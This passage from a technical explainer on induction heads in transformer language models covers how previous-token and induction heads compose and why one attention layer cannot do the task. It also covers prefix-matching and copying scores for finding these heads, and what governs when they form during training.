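Each doubling of the sequence length adds only about 0.7 to the required score, but a score that is high enough for a paragraph is still too low for a book. The requirement applies to the gap between the matching position's score and the scores of the other positions. If token embeddings overlap, the other positions score above zero and the gap shrinks.

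Training can widen the gap by enlarging the weights. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) studied a simplified attention model that can implement the two-head circuit. In some experiments, gradient descent kept enlarging the weights while their direction settled, so attention became increasingly concentrated on the match. They proved that this happens whenever the training loss approaches zero, under certain technical conditions.

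### Composition through keys, queries and values

The induction head works because one of its matrices reads the output of an earlier head. *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024) names the three kinds of composition after the matrix that reads this output: $W_K$ in K-composition, $W_Q$ in Q-composition and $W_V$ in V-composition.

After the previous-token head has acted, the stream at position s is $e_s + P e_{s-1}$, where $e_s$ is now the embedding of the token at s. With $W = W_Q^\top W_K$ for the induction head, the score between destination t and source s multiplies out to

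$$e_t^\top W e_s \;+\; e_t^\top W P e_{s-1} \;+\; (Pe_{t-1})^\top W e_s \;+\; (Pe_{t-1})^\top W P e_{s-1}$$

The K-composition term, $e_t^\top W P e_{s-1}$, compares the current token with the token before the source, as induction requires. The Q-composition term, $(Pe_{t-1})^\top W e_s$, compares the token before the current one with the source token. If the Q-composition term were large for equal tokens, the last A in A B C D A would attend to D.

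V-composition changes what a head moves instead of where it attends. For example, two previous-token heads in successive layers can carry a token's embedding forward by two positions. The induction circuit does not need V-composition. When Elhage and colleagues removed all such chained movements from a two-layer model and kept the attention patterns fixed, the loss changed little.

To find which heads compose, they multiplied the later head's QK matrix by the earlier head's OV matrix and measured the size of the product:

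$$\frac{\|W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^{(2)}\|_F\; \|W_{OV}^{(1)}\|_F}$$

The subscript F denotes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This version measures K-composition, and the other two kinds have similar formulas. Random matrices also give a positive value, so the researchers subtracted the average for random matrices of the same shape.

Their original figure showed the induction heads composing with just one first-layer head, a previous-token head. They later found an error in their code. The corrected figure keeps that connection but adds others, and two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head circuit is therefore a simplification even in this small model.

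In the sequence A B C D A, a transformer can also locate B by its position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) reports evidence of this in GPT-2. An early head attends from the last A to the first and copies its positional embedding, which encodes position 1. The induction head converts this to position 2 in its query, which matches the key at B. This is Q-composition because the early head's output enters the query.

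Adding one to a position s is easy if positional embeddings are made of pairs $(\cos \omega s, \sin \omega s)$, because rotating each pair by its angle ω moves any position forward by one. With ω = 30°, position 1 lies at 30°, and the rotation takes it to 60°, which is position 2. A single pair is imprecise, since the rotated vector also has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with position 3. The model therefore needs pairs with many different angles.

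This route requires positional information in the residual stream, where a head can copy it. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, that information enters only the queries and keys. Rotary embeddings, a popular design, also encode position only in the queries and keys, by rotating them.

### Why one attention layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, a position's key depends only on its token and its place in the text. The right continuation of A B C D A is B, while the right continuation of C B A D A is D. B, D and the final A occupy the same positions in both sequences, so the keys for B and D and the query from the final A are also the same. The ratio between the attention weights on B and D therefore can't change, and a head that copies what it attends to will favour the same token in both sequences.

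Olsson and colleagues tested whether the key was really what one-layer models lacked. They altered the architecture so that each key became a mixture of the current and the previous position's keys:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here σ maps each head's learned number α to a value between 0 and 1. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, measured by how much lower the loss is late in a text than early on. Ordinary one-layer models developed very little.

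Several heads might still solve the task together by some less obvious method. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove a limit on this. In their version of the task, the model must output, at every position, the token that came right after the most recent earlier copy of the current token, or a blank if there is none. The model has H heads, m dimensions and p bits of precision. Its queries, keys and values may be any functions of a token and its position. Any further computation at a single position may follow the heads, so an MLP after them would not help. If such a model is correct on every sequence of length T over an alphabet of three symbols, then

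$$H m p \ge c\,T$$

for some constant c.

In the proof, Alice has a string of b bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. She can send Bob only one message. Since he could want any bit, the message must be at least b bits long.

They now write a sequence together. Bob fills the odd positions with zeros, except for a question mark just before the bit he wants. Alice's bits fill the even positions, and a final question mark ends the sequence. If Alice has 1 0 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is

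$$0\;1\;?\;0\;0\;1\;?$$

The correct output at the end is the symbol after the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

A head's output is a weighted sum of values divided by the sum of the weights, and both sums split into a part from Alice's positions and a part from Bob's. In a one-layer model, Alice can compute her part without knowing Bob's symbols. She then sends only m + 1 numbers per head, or roughly Hmp bits in total, and Bob can work out the model's answer. So Hmp must be at least proportional to b, which is (T − 1)/2. The argument fails with two layers because a previous-token head can copy Bob's symbols into Alice's positions.

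The theorem describes how model size must grow with input length and does not by itself rule out one-layer models of ordinary size. A model with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has an Hmp of about 147,000, far more than the 2,048-token context of Elhage and colleagues' models. The evidence that one-layer models of this size fail in practice comes from experiments. Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in their one-layer models, and Sanford and colleagues cite an earlier study that had difficulty training one-layer models on the task.

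One attention head per layer is enough for a two-layer transformer to copy in context. If the vocabulary is no larger than the text length T, the width can stay constant as T grows, and the precision only has to grow like log T. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that the basic circuit needs no MLPs. The first layer can use only relative position and the second only token similarity, as in the worked example.

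### Reading copying from the weights

Whether a head copies can be read from the table of its OV circuit's effects on the logits:

$$M = W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

Elhage and colleagues look for copying in the eigenvalues of M. If $Mv = \lambda v$ and λ is a positive real number, reading the mixture of tokens v raises the logits of the same mixture. The mixture might be all plural words, or several spellings of one word. A random matrix has many complex eigenvalues and about as many positive as negative ones, so a head whose eigenvalues are almost all positive is unusual.

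M has billions of entries, but computing its eigenvalues takes little compute. For any product AB, the nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of BA, so the small matrix $W_V W_E W_U W_O$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as M. This matrix has only as many rows as the head has dimensions, often 64.

By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mostly copying, so positive eigenvalues alone don't identify induction heads. Elhage and colleagues also applied the test to the matching step, using the matrix $W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K P W_E$, whose eigenvalues should be positive if equal tokens get high scores. All the induction heads in their two-layer model were near the positive extreme on both tests. The researchers had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, but strong composition can have either sign, so the positive eigenvalues are separate evidence.

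A matrix can pass the test without copying every token. For a vocabulary of two tokens, consider

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -3 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2. Reading the first token raises that token's own logit by 4, but reading the second lowers its own logit by 1. This is possible because the eigenvectors are not at right angles. Since the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Checking each diagonal entry would show that the second token lowers its own logit.

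The test also can't distinguish copying a token from copying a property. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, and it is unclear whether this should count as copying. The test can also miss copying that later layers complete, because M includes only the direct path from the head to the logits.

### Several earlier matches

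In natural text, a token has often appeared more than once before, followed by different tokens. In the sequence A B A C A B A, three positions carry the mark A, two holding B and one holding C. Each has the same score of 5, so each receives attention of $e^5/(3e^5+4)$, or 0.33. The head's attention is therefore 0.66 on B and 0.33 on C, nearly the proportions in which they followed A.

A head that averages in this way is a statistical induction head. To return only the most recent match, as Sanford and colleagues' task requires, the head needs an extra score for recency. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that the induction task has several variants with slightly different solutions.

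Attention weights in the right proportions do not guarantee the right probabilities, because the final softmax exponentiates the logits. If full attention raises a logit by 4, B ends up about 3.7 times as probable as C instead of twice. An increase of 2.1 would give the correct ratio here, but not for all pairs of counts.

The observed frequencies aren't the best forecast either. Suppose that each sequence comes from a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the current one. If every set of these probabilities is equally likely in advance, the optimal forecast comes from adding 1 to each count before converting the counts to probabilities. For the tokens A, B and C, this gives 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

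Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained transformers on sequences generated by Markov chains, with a new chain for each sequence. The models formed statistical induction heads and predicted accurately from the pairs of adjacent tokens in the sequence. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) describes their performance as close to optimal, but notes that the study assumed unlimited training data and did not explore how robust the model was to changes in the distribution of chains.

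### Matching longer prefixes

Matching a single token is often not enough to predict the next one. After X A B … Y A C … X A, a head that matches only the last token attends equally to B and C, even though the X before the final A suggests that B comes next. A head that matches the last r tokens would favor B with r = 2.

One way to build it is to add heads to the first layer, so that each position also receives information from the token two places back. In some two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues saw a first-layer head that attends further back than the previous token, and they presume it serves this purpose. Earlier theoretical constructions used r heads in the first layer or added a third layer.

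*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each can match prefixes of any fixed length and return the frequencies of the tokens that came next. The first head attends to the last r tokens and gives each a weight proportional to 3 to the power of its distance. In the example, B's position receives

$$v_B = \frac{3e_A + 9e_X}{12} = 0.25\,e_A + 0.75\,e_X$$

An MLP between the layers produces a similar summary that ends with the current token. It starts from the weighted sum, removes the most distant token and adds the current one. At the last A, this gives $(e_A + 3e_X)/4$, which equals $v_B$. The second head scores positions by the cosine between the two summaries. B's position scores 1, while C's, whose summary shares only the A, scores 0.1.

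The theorem has several conditions:

- relative positional encodings, and an MLP between the attention layers
- a modified layer normalisation that divides a vector by its length
- a width of 6S + 3, where S is the size of the vocabulary
- a number of bits per parameter that grows with log T + r, for an error of order 1/T

The final step also uses a ReLU instead of the usual softmax. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the required width is 300,003, far more than the few thousand dimensions of typical language models. The construction gives every token its own dimension, so it avoids superposition.

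Precision is necessary because some positions almost match the prefix. A position that differs from the prefix only in the nearest token has a cosine of 0.9 for r = 2 but 0.99986 for r = 5. In a text of 2,048 tokens, a true match needs to score 11 points higher than such a position, so for r = 5 the head would have to multiply its cosines by about 80,000.

The paper's only proof about whether training finds these weights is for r = 1, in a reduced model that optimises the positional weights and one attention scale, with the other parts already close to their best values. In an experiment with r = 3, the trained first head's attention rose over the three preceding tokens and dropped to zero beyond them, as in the construction.

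### Matching by similarity and by meaning

Nothing in the circuit requires the query and the mark to be identical. *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) quotes a general formula for the output of an induction head:

$$\sum_s \pi_s\, x_s, \qquad \pi_s = \text{softmax}_s\big(\text{sim}(x_{t-r+1}, \dots, x_t;\; x_{s-r}, \dots, x_{s-1})\big)$$

The function sim uses a learned matrix to compare the last r vectors with the r vectors before position s. If the matrix gives high scores only to identical tokens, the head copies literally. If earlier layers give "temple" and the German "Tempel" vectors with a cosine of 0.8, a match score of 5 drops to 4. The matching position still gets 0.93 of the attention against four other positions.

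Gonon and colleagues show that training can produce a circuit that matches by similarity. Their inputs are random vectors instead of words. The last vector is correlated with one earlier vector but not equal to it, and the model has to output a transformed copy of the vector that follows the earlier one. They trained models with 2 to 32 layers, and every model that solved the task had strong previous-token and induction heads. They then froze the attention blocks of a trained model, replaced its input and output layers, and trained only the new layers. The model quickly learned a task on handwritten characters, so the circuit did not depend on the statistics of the random vectors.

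For language, the evidence consists of individual examples. Olsson and colleagues tested a head in a model with 13 billion parameters on a sentence given in English, French and German. As the model processed the translations, the head attended to the word in the earlier version whose translation should come next, even where the word order differed. It did not always raise the logit of the correct translation directly, and the researchers guess that later layers do the remaining processing.

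Another head in the same model worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. From the colon, the head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Both heads also matched and copied repeated random tokens, so they count as induction heads by the ordinary definition. The researchers could not trace either mechanism through the weights, because the model has MLPs. They hypothesize that these heads apply the same circuit to more abstract features.

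Some heads match a whole word to a fragment of it. Tokenizers often have a single token for " Ralph" with a space in front, but split "Ralph" into "R" and "alph" without the space, for instance after an opening quotation mark. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues saw heads that attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". This resembles induction but needs no previous-token head, because the weights can store which fragments belong to which word. It therefore works only for words whose fragments the model learned in training, whereas the two-head circuit can continue a repeated sequence of random tokens.

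## Finding induction heads in a trained model

An induction head can continue any repeated sequence, even a meaningless one. The standard way to find these heads is to give the model a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of it, and record where each head attends during the copy. The test uses only the attention patterns, so it works on large models whose weights are too complicated to multiply out.

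### The repeated-token test

1. Draw N = 50 random tokens from the vocabulary, leaving out special tokens.
2. Write the sequence twice, with a start token in front.
3. Run the model and save the attention pattern of every head.
4. At each token in the second copy, record the head's attention to the token that came right after the same token in the first copy.
5. Average over the positions, and then over several sequences.

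If the start token has position 0, the first copy fills positions 1 to N and the second N + 1 to 2N. For a token at position t in the second copy, the earlier copy is at t − N and the token after it is at t − N + 1. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026), which averages over 40 sequences, defines the prefix-matching score of a head as

$$PM = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=N+1}^{2N-1} A_{t,\;t-N+1}$$

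where A is the head's attention pattern. Take N = 4 and the tokens A B C D. At the second A (t = 5), a head might have this row of attention weights:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | A | B | C | D | A |
| Attention | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The target is position 5 − 4 + 1 = 2, which holds B, so this row contributes 0.80. If the rows for the second B and the second C contribute 0.70 and 0.90, the head's score is 0.80.

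Without the + 1, the test would find heads that attend to the earlier copy of the current token, which has a weight of only 0.03 here. Olsson and colleagues name the token *before* the earlier copy when they describe how they computed the score. But by their definition an induction head attends to the token that should come next, and later formulas use that token.

### Why the tokens are random

Suppose a news article mentions "New York" twice. At the second "New", a head may attend to the earlier "York" because the two words often occur together, rather than because "York" followed "New" earlier in the article. The model could also predict "York" because it learned the phrase in training. Neither the attention nor the correct prediction would then be evidence of induction.

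With uniformly random tokens, training gives the model no information about which token follows which, so it can't predict the first copy and can predict the second only by using the first. The target is always N − 1 positions back, however, so a head that always attended 49 positions back would get a perfect score at N = 50 without matching any tokens. The test is therefore worth repeating with a different N.

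A high score also does not show how the head finds its target, because the positional mechanism that Olsson and colleagues reported in GPT-2 produces the same attention pattern as matching on the previous token.

The choice of random tokens affects how high the scores are more than which heads score highly. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) tested SpiritLM, a model with separate tokens for text and speech, on random text, random speech and a mixture of the two. High scores appeared in similar places in the network each time, but their size varied.

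### Copying, previous tokens and accuracy

The prefix-matching score covers only the QK side of a head. To see what the head writes, researchers use direct logit attribution, as in the cupboard example. For a head's output u, the effect on the logit of token v is

$$\ell_v = (W_U\, u)_v$$

A head with larger outputs has larger effects on all logits, so the raw numbers are hard to compare between heads. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) therefore compares the effect on the correct next token with the effects on 512 random tokens that do not occur in the sequence:

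$$z = \frac{\ell_{target} - \text{mean}(\ell_{random})}{\text{sd}(\ell_{random})}$$

If a head raises the target's logit by 0.9, and its effects on the random tokens have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, then z = 4. A head that writes nothing relevant has a z near 0, and one that lowers the target's logit has a negative z.

Olsson and colleagues' original copying score measures how much a head raises the logit of whichever token it attends to, compared with all the tokens in the sequence. It runs from −1 to 1. A head that copies from the wrong place can score high on this measure but not on z. The score also replaces negative effects with zero, so a head that lowers the attended token's logit and a head that leaves it unchanged both score near −1.

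Both measures leave out later layers, which may cancel what the head writes, as they did for head L0H2 in GELU-4L.

To find candidates for the first head of the circuit, Olsson and colleagues average each head's attention to the preceding token on ordinary text:

$$PT = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} A_{t,\;t-1}$$

A high previous-token score does not show that any induction head reads that head's output. This link can be checked by computing, for each earlier head, the matrix that compares the current token with the token before the source, then weighting each matrix by that head's previous-token score and taking the trace of the sum. In the small attention-only models tested, this number agreed well with the prefix-matching score.

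The last companion measure concerns the whole model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, count how often the model's top prediction is correct in the second copy. A perfect copier would get about 49 of 50 tokens right, because nothing signals that the repeat is about to start and so the first token is unpredictable. They also record the average rank of the correct token, which, unlike accuracy, changes when that token moves from last place in a vocabulary of 50,257 to second place.

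Whole-model measures can expose failures that head scores miss. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) measured the loss on the second copy in models with 1.7 billion parameters. On sequences of 2,048 tokens, the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8, higher than the 10.8 from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. This model had trained on contexts of 4,096 tokens, and it had more than a dozen induction heads by the same test on sequences of 128 tokens.

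### Sequence length and chance

A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each position about 1/t at position t. Averaged over the second copy, this comes to roughly

$$\frac{\ln 2}{N}$$

or 0.014 for N = 50. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 common tokens instead of 50, which lowers the chance level to 0.0007.

Longer sequences also lower the scores of real induction heads, because attention to the match falls as the text grows. With a match score of 5, as in the earlier five-token example, a head's attention to the match halfway through the second copy is 0.67 when N = 50 but 0.09 when N = 1,000. With a threshold of 0.3, this head would count as an induction head in the first test but not in the second, although its weights are the same.

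In very short sequences, a head can get a high score by chance. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention patterns to find how high a score must be to be significant at the 1% level. The thresholds were 0.72, 0.35 and 0.16 for models with contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens. A score of 0.5 would therefore be strong evidence in a normal language model but weak evidence in a model with a four-token context.

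The score also depends on the number of copies. Olsson and colleagues used four copies of a 25-token sequence, so a token in the last copy has three correct targets. If each target counts separately in the average, even a perfect head scores only about 0.5, because its attention weights at each position must add up to 1.

Omitting the start token can hide induction heads. Olsson and colleagues warn that without it, some heads that match prefixes on real text get abnormally low scores. Some protocols omit it, such as the one in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), which uses only 50 tokens and their repeat, 100 in all.

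### Where to draw the line

No threshold follows from the definition of an induction head. Suppose a model with 144 heads has the scores 0.95, 0.82, 0.61, 0.34, 0.28, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.04, and the other 136 heads score 0.02. The number of induction heads then depends on the rule:

| Rule | Heads counted |
|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 3 |
| Above 0.3 | 4 |
| Above 0.1 | 6 |
| Top 5% of heads | 7 |
| Elbow rule | 6 |

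The elbow rule comes from the fine-tuning study just mentioned. It sorts the scores and draws a straight line from the first to the last. The elbow is the rank at which the curve lies furthest from that line. The number of heads to keep is

$$K = \max\big(\min(K_{elbow},\, K_{0.1}),\, K_{0.3}\big)$$

where $K_{0.1}$ and $K_{0.3}$ are the numbers of heads above 0.1 and 0.3. In the example the elbow is at rank 9, in the flat tail, so the cut-off of 0.1 decides the result.

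A percentile rule selects about seven heads in any 144-head model, even an untrained one, so it can rank heads but can't by itself show that a model has induction heads.

Reporting only the highest-scoring head avoids the need for a threshold. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, July 2026 preprint) does this for eight small open models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. The top scores ranged from 0.869 in Pythia-70M to 0.978 in Pythia-160M, compared with a reported chance level of about 0.011. Each model almost certainly has at least one head with the right attention pattern. The scores are much less informative about how well the models copy, because nearly all of them are close to the maximum. Across the eight models, the top score had a rank correlation of 0.57 with a measure of in-context gain, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

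The number of induction heads found in larger models depends on the model and the rule used to count them. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more, and some scored as high as 0.98. The sycophancy study required a head to be in the top 5% for both prefix matching and z. Godey and Artzi counted heads above 0.3 in ordinary models and in models with an added output component that can point to an earlier token and copy it.

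| Model | Rule | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Prefix matching of at least 0.3 | About 31 of 1,024 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Top 5% on both scores | 7 of 1,024 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Top 5% on both scores | 15 of 1,024 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Top 5% on both scores | 5 of 672 |
| Ordinary 1.7B models | Prefix matching above 0.3 | 13 to 15 |
| 1.7B models with a copying component | Prefix matching above 0.3 | 4 |

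If the two scores were unrelated, we would expect about 2.6 of 1,024 heads to be in the top 5% on both. The counts of 7 and 15 are higher, but a few of those heads could still be there by chance.

The models with the copying component copied better than the ordinary ones despite having fewer induction heads. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor measure of how well a model copies, at least across different architectures.

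Induction heads can be at very different depths. In the small attention-only models of Olsson and colleagues, they were in the last layer. In their models with 24 and 40 layers, most were in the first half, where a search limited to late layers would have missed them.

### Heads that pass without copying

The 2024 Llama study argues that prefix matching is enough to identify induction heads, because many less relevant heads also have high copying scores. That is a good reason not to use copying scores alone, but it does not show that every head that matches prefixes also copies. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only seven of the about 51 heads in the top 5% for prefix matching are also in the top 5% for copying.

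The sycophancy study identified "opinion heads", through which a user's stated opinion influences the model's answer. Five of the 20 opinion heads in Mistral and three of the 20 in Gemma passed the prefix-matching threshold, but none passed the copying threshold. Someone who looked only at attention would have mistaken these eight for induction heads.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reached a similar result by a different method, which traces a head's behaviour back to the training examples that promote it. A version of the method that used only prefix matching was worse at finding these examples than one that also used the head's output.

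Olsson and colleagues found that heads with positive prefix-matching scores were more likely to have positive copying scores, and that this link was stronger among the highest-scoring heads. A head with a prefix-matching score of 0.95 is therefore probably a good candidate for an induction head even before anyone measures its copying score, but a head that scores 0.35 needs the copying test.

A head can also attend to the right token but lower its logit. Its prefix-matching score may be as high as that of a head that copies, so distinguishing the two requires a signed measure such as z.

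### Copying that the test misses

Several weak heads can together raise a token's logit as much as one strong head. Suppose, as in the worked example of the circuit, that full attention to a token raises its logit by 4. In one model, a single head with an attention weight of 0.97 on B adds 3.9. In another, five heads with a weight of 0.2 add 0.8 each, or 4.0 in total. With a threshold of 0.3, we would count one induction head in the first model and none in the second, although they copy about equally well. Measuring each model's accuracy on the second copy would reveal the error.

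Even when one head stands out, others may be able to copy without it. When Saldaña Ulloa removed the top-scoring head from each of three GPT-2 models, copying hardly changed, although the removed heads had scored between 0.935 and 0.964.

### Random tokens and ordinary text

A high score on random tokens does not show what a head mostly does on real text. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) found that heads important for few-shot tasks in OPT-66B tended to have higher prefix-matching scores. Because those tasks require more than literal copying, the paper concluded that the model's induction heads can also do more sophisticated work.

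The two groups overlap only partially. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified the ten heads in GPT-J whose outputs had the largest effect on few-shot tasks. Three of them also had fairly high prefix-matching scores, of 0.56, 0.49 and 0.31. All three pass a threshold of 0.3, but only one passes 0.5, so the reported overlap depends on the threshold.

A head with a low induction score can still use the context. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) searched Qwen2.5-1.5B for the heads that matter most when the model answers from information in its prompt. The top two ranked 188th and 333rd of 336 by induction score, and only one of the top eight ranked in the top ten.

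## Predicting when induction heads form in training

Researchers can find when a model's induction heads form by computing prefix-matching scores on copies of the model saved during training. Olsson and colleagues did this for 34 transformers in 2022 and found that the heads appear suddenly, early in training.

### A bump in the loss curve

In the models with at least two layers, prefix-matching scores stayed low, then jumped roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. For the large models, this was 1 or 2% of the way through training. In the small models, the jump seems to have come somewhat earlier, at 1 to 3 billion tokens.

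In-context learning, measured by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, improved at the same time. The difference was less than 0.15 nats before the jump (a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats, which corresponds to giving the correct token about 1.5 times the probability. It hardly changed for the rest of training, and it was nearly the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters.

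The training loss also had a visible bump. A loss curve normally falls more and more slowly, and this was the only stretch where it did not. One-layer models had no bump, no jump in scores and little in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues call this a phase change. After it, one of their models was much better at predicting the last token of "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. It was worse at predicting "Potter" in the paragraph's first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Copying earlier text would produce both changes, but whether induction heads cause the wider improvement is a separate question.

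The phase change came at a similar point in training in models of very different sizes, and in small models trained only on books. This could be because the models shared training settings. All of them had a context length of 8,192 tokens and, at this stage, processed about a million tokens per weight update. Those trained on the same dataset also saw the same text in the same order.

### A law for the timing

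Aoyama and colleagues trained models with batch sizes (sequences per update) from 4 to 512 and context lengths from 4 to 2,048 tokens. Most had two layers and 50 million parameters, and the largest had 350 million. They also examined six public Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

To date the formation of induction heads, they plotted the best head's prefix-matching score over training and fitted three straight segments to it, for the initial plateau, the rise and the final plateau. The point where the first two segments meet is the emergence point. From 35 models, they found that the number of updates before this point is approximately

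$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

where B is the batch size and C the context length. For B = 16 and C = 1,024, this gives

$$U = \frac{574{,}000}{2.79 \times 73.5} \approx 2{,}800$$

Each update covers 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so the heads should begin to form after about 46 million tokens.

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates needed for induction heads to form by 23%, but raises the number of tokens needed by 55% because each update covers twice as many tokens. Doubling the context length cuts the updates by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%.

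The predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlate at r = .986. This overstates the law's accuracy, because both numbers are a count of updates multiplied by the same B × C. A stricter test is to predict the number of updates for models left out of the fit. In five such tests, the law explained 77 to 93% of the variance in the logarithm of the number of updates.

Aoyama and colleagues also ran six settings with three random seeds each. The observed values below are averages over the seeds, reading the published figures as base-10 logarithms:

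| Batch size | Context length | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Observed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

The law gets the order of magnitude right, but some of its predictions are well off. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the number of updates by 11% instead of the predicted 35%, and increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 reduced it by 16% instead of 40%. The benefits of longer contexts and larger batches both seem to level off.

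The effect of context length might even reverse at the longest contexts, where Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that induction heads emerge later. They suggest a possible reason is that a longer context contains more wrong positions a head could attend to, as well as more repetition to learn from. They add that the law may hold only for shorter contexts, where the extra repetition matters more.

The small models of Olsson and colleagues are consistent with this doubt. For their context of 8,192 tokens and updates of a million tokens, the law predicts that induction heads form after about 0.37 billion tokens, which is several times too early. That context is four times the longest in the fit. The learning rate also rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may have delayed the heads' formation, and the law has no term for the learning rate.

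Model size made no significant difference to when induction heads formed in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. When Aoyama and colleagues added model size to the formula, its exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. Over this 140-fold range, the interval is consistent with the largest models needing anywhere from about half to nearly twice as many updates as the smallest. The evidence is weaker for large models because all those above 350 million parameters were Pythia models with the same batch size and context length.

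A model whose induction heads form earlier is not necessarily better. With a context of 1,024 tokens and a fixed amount of training text, the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64. With larger batches, the heads formed after fewer updates, but the final loss was higher.

### What the training text must contain

Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads; no head's score rose above chance. More than 95% of sequences this short contain no repeated pair of adjacent tokens, so copying could hardly improve the models' predictions.

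To test repetition separately from context length, Aoyama and colleagues kept the context at 64 tokens and selected which stretches of text to train on. When only 30% of the stretches contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. Higher percentages made the scores rise more steeply but did not significantly change when the rise began.

They then split repetition into two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In "the cat sat the cat ran", the second "the" and the second "cat" are repeats, so the frequency is 2/6. The second "the" is again followed by "cat", but the second "cat" is followed by "ran" instead of "sat", so the reliability is 1/2.

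The researchers trained 60 models on artificial text that had the word-pair statistics of web pages but chosen values of frequency and reliability. Induction heads formed only when both were high enough. In a model fitted to the results, the best head reaches a score of 0.5 when

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

The reliability required for induction heads to form is 0.37 if 10% of tokens are repeats and 0.20 if 50% are. Reliability matters more than frequency. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produced induction heads, while a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1 did not, although the number of repeated pairs is the same.

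These thresholds do not apply directly to natural text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, stretches of 64 tokens have an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of 0.07. The formula would require a reliability of 0.30 for induction heads to form, yet they did form in models trained on this text with that context length. One possible explanation is that the artificial text spreads repetition evenly over all tokens, while natural text may concentrate it in names and set phrases, where copying is usually correct even if the average reliability is low.

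Repetition alone was not always enough for induction heads to form. In another experiment, the researchers generated text from random processes and again set the frequency and reliability. When each token was drawn independently of the one before it, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with both values at 0.9. Some heads in these models still raised the logit of the correct token, and the researchers could not explain how.

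At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, close to the threshold, induction heads formed only when the text had all three of these properties: the next token depended on the current one, a few tokens were very common and most were rare, and tokens fell into categories with similar continuations. Natural language has all three.

### Why the change is abrupt

An abrupt change also occurs in the Gaussian match-and-copy task, whose inputs are random vectors, so it does not require anything specific to language. Memorising associations does not help in this task, because every sequence is new and its vectors are independent except for the link between the last vector and its match.

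Gonon and colleagues found that the loss on this task stays flat, drops sharply and then flattens again. The scores for previous-token heads and induction heads stay near chance during the first plateau and rise to nearly 1 as the loss drops. The same pattern appeared in models with different depths, context lengths and training settings, although these affected when the loss dropped and how sharply. The sudden change therefore does not depend on a particular passage in the training text or on uneven word frequencies.

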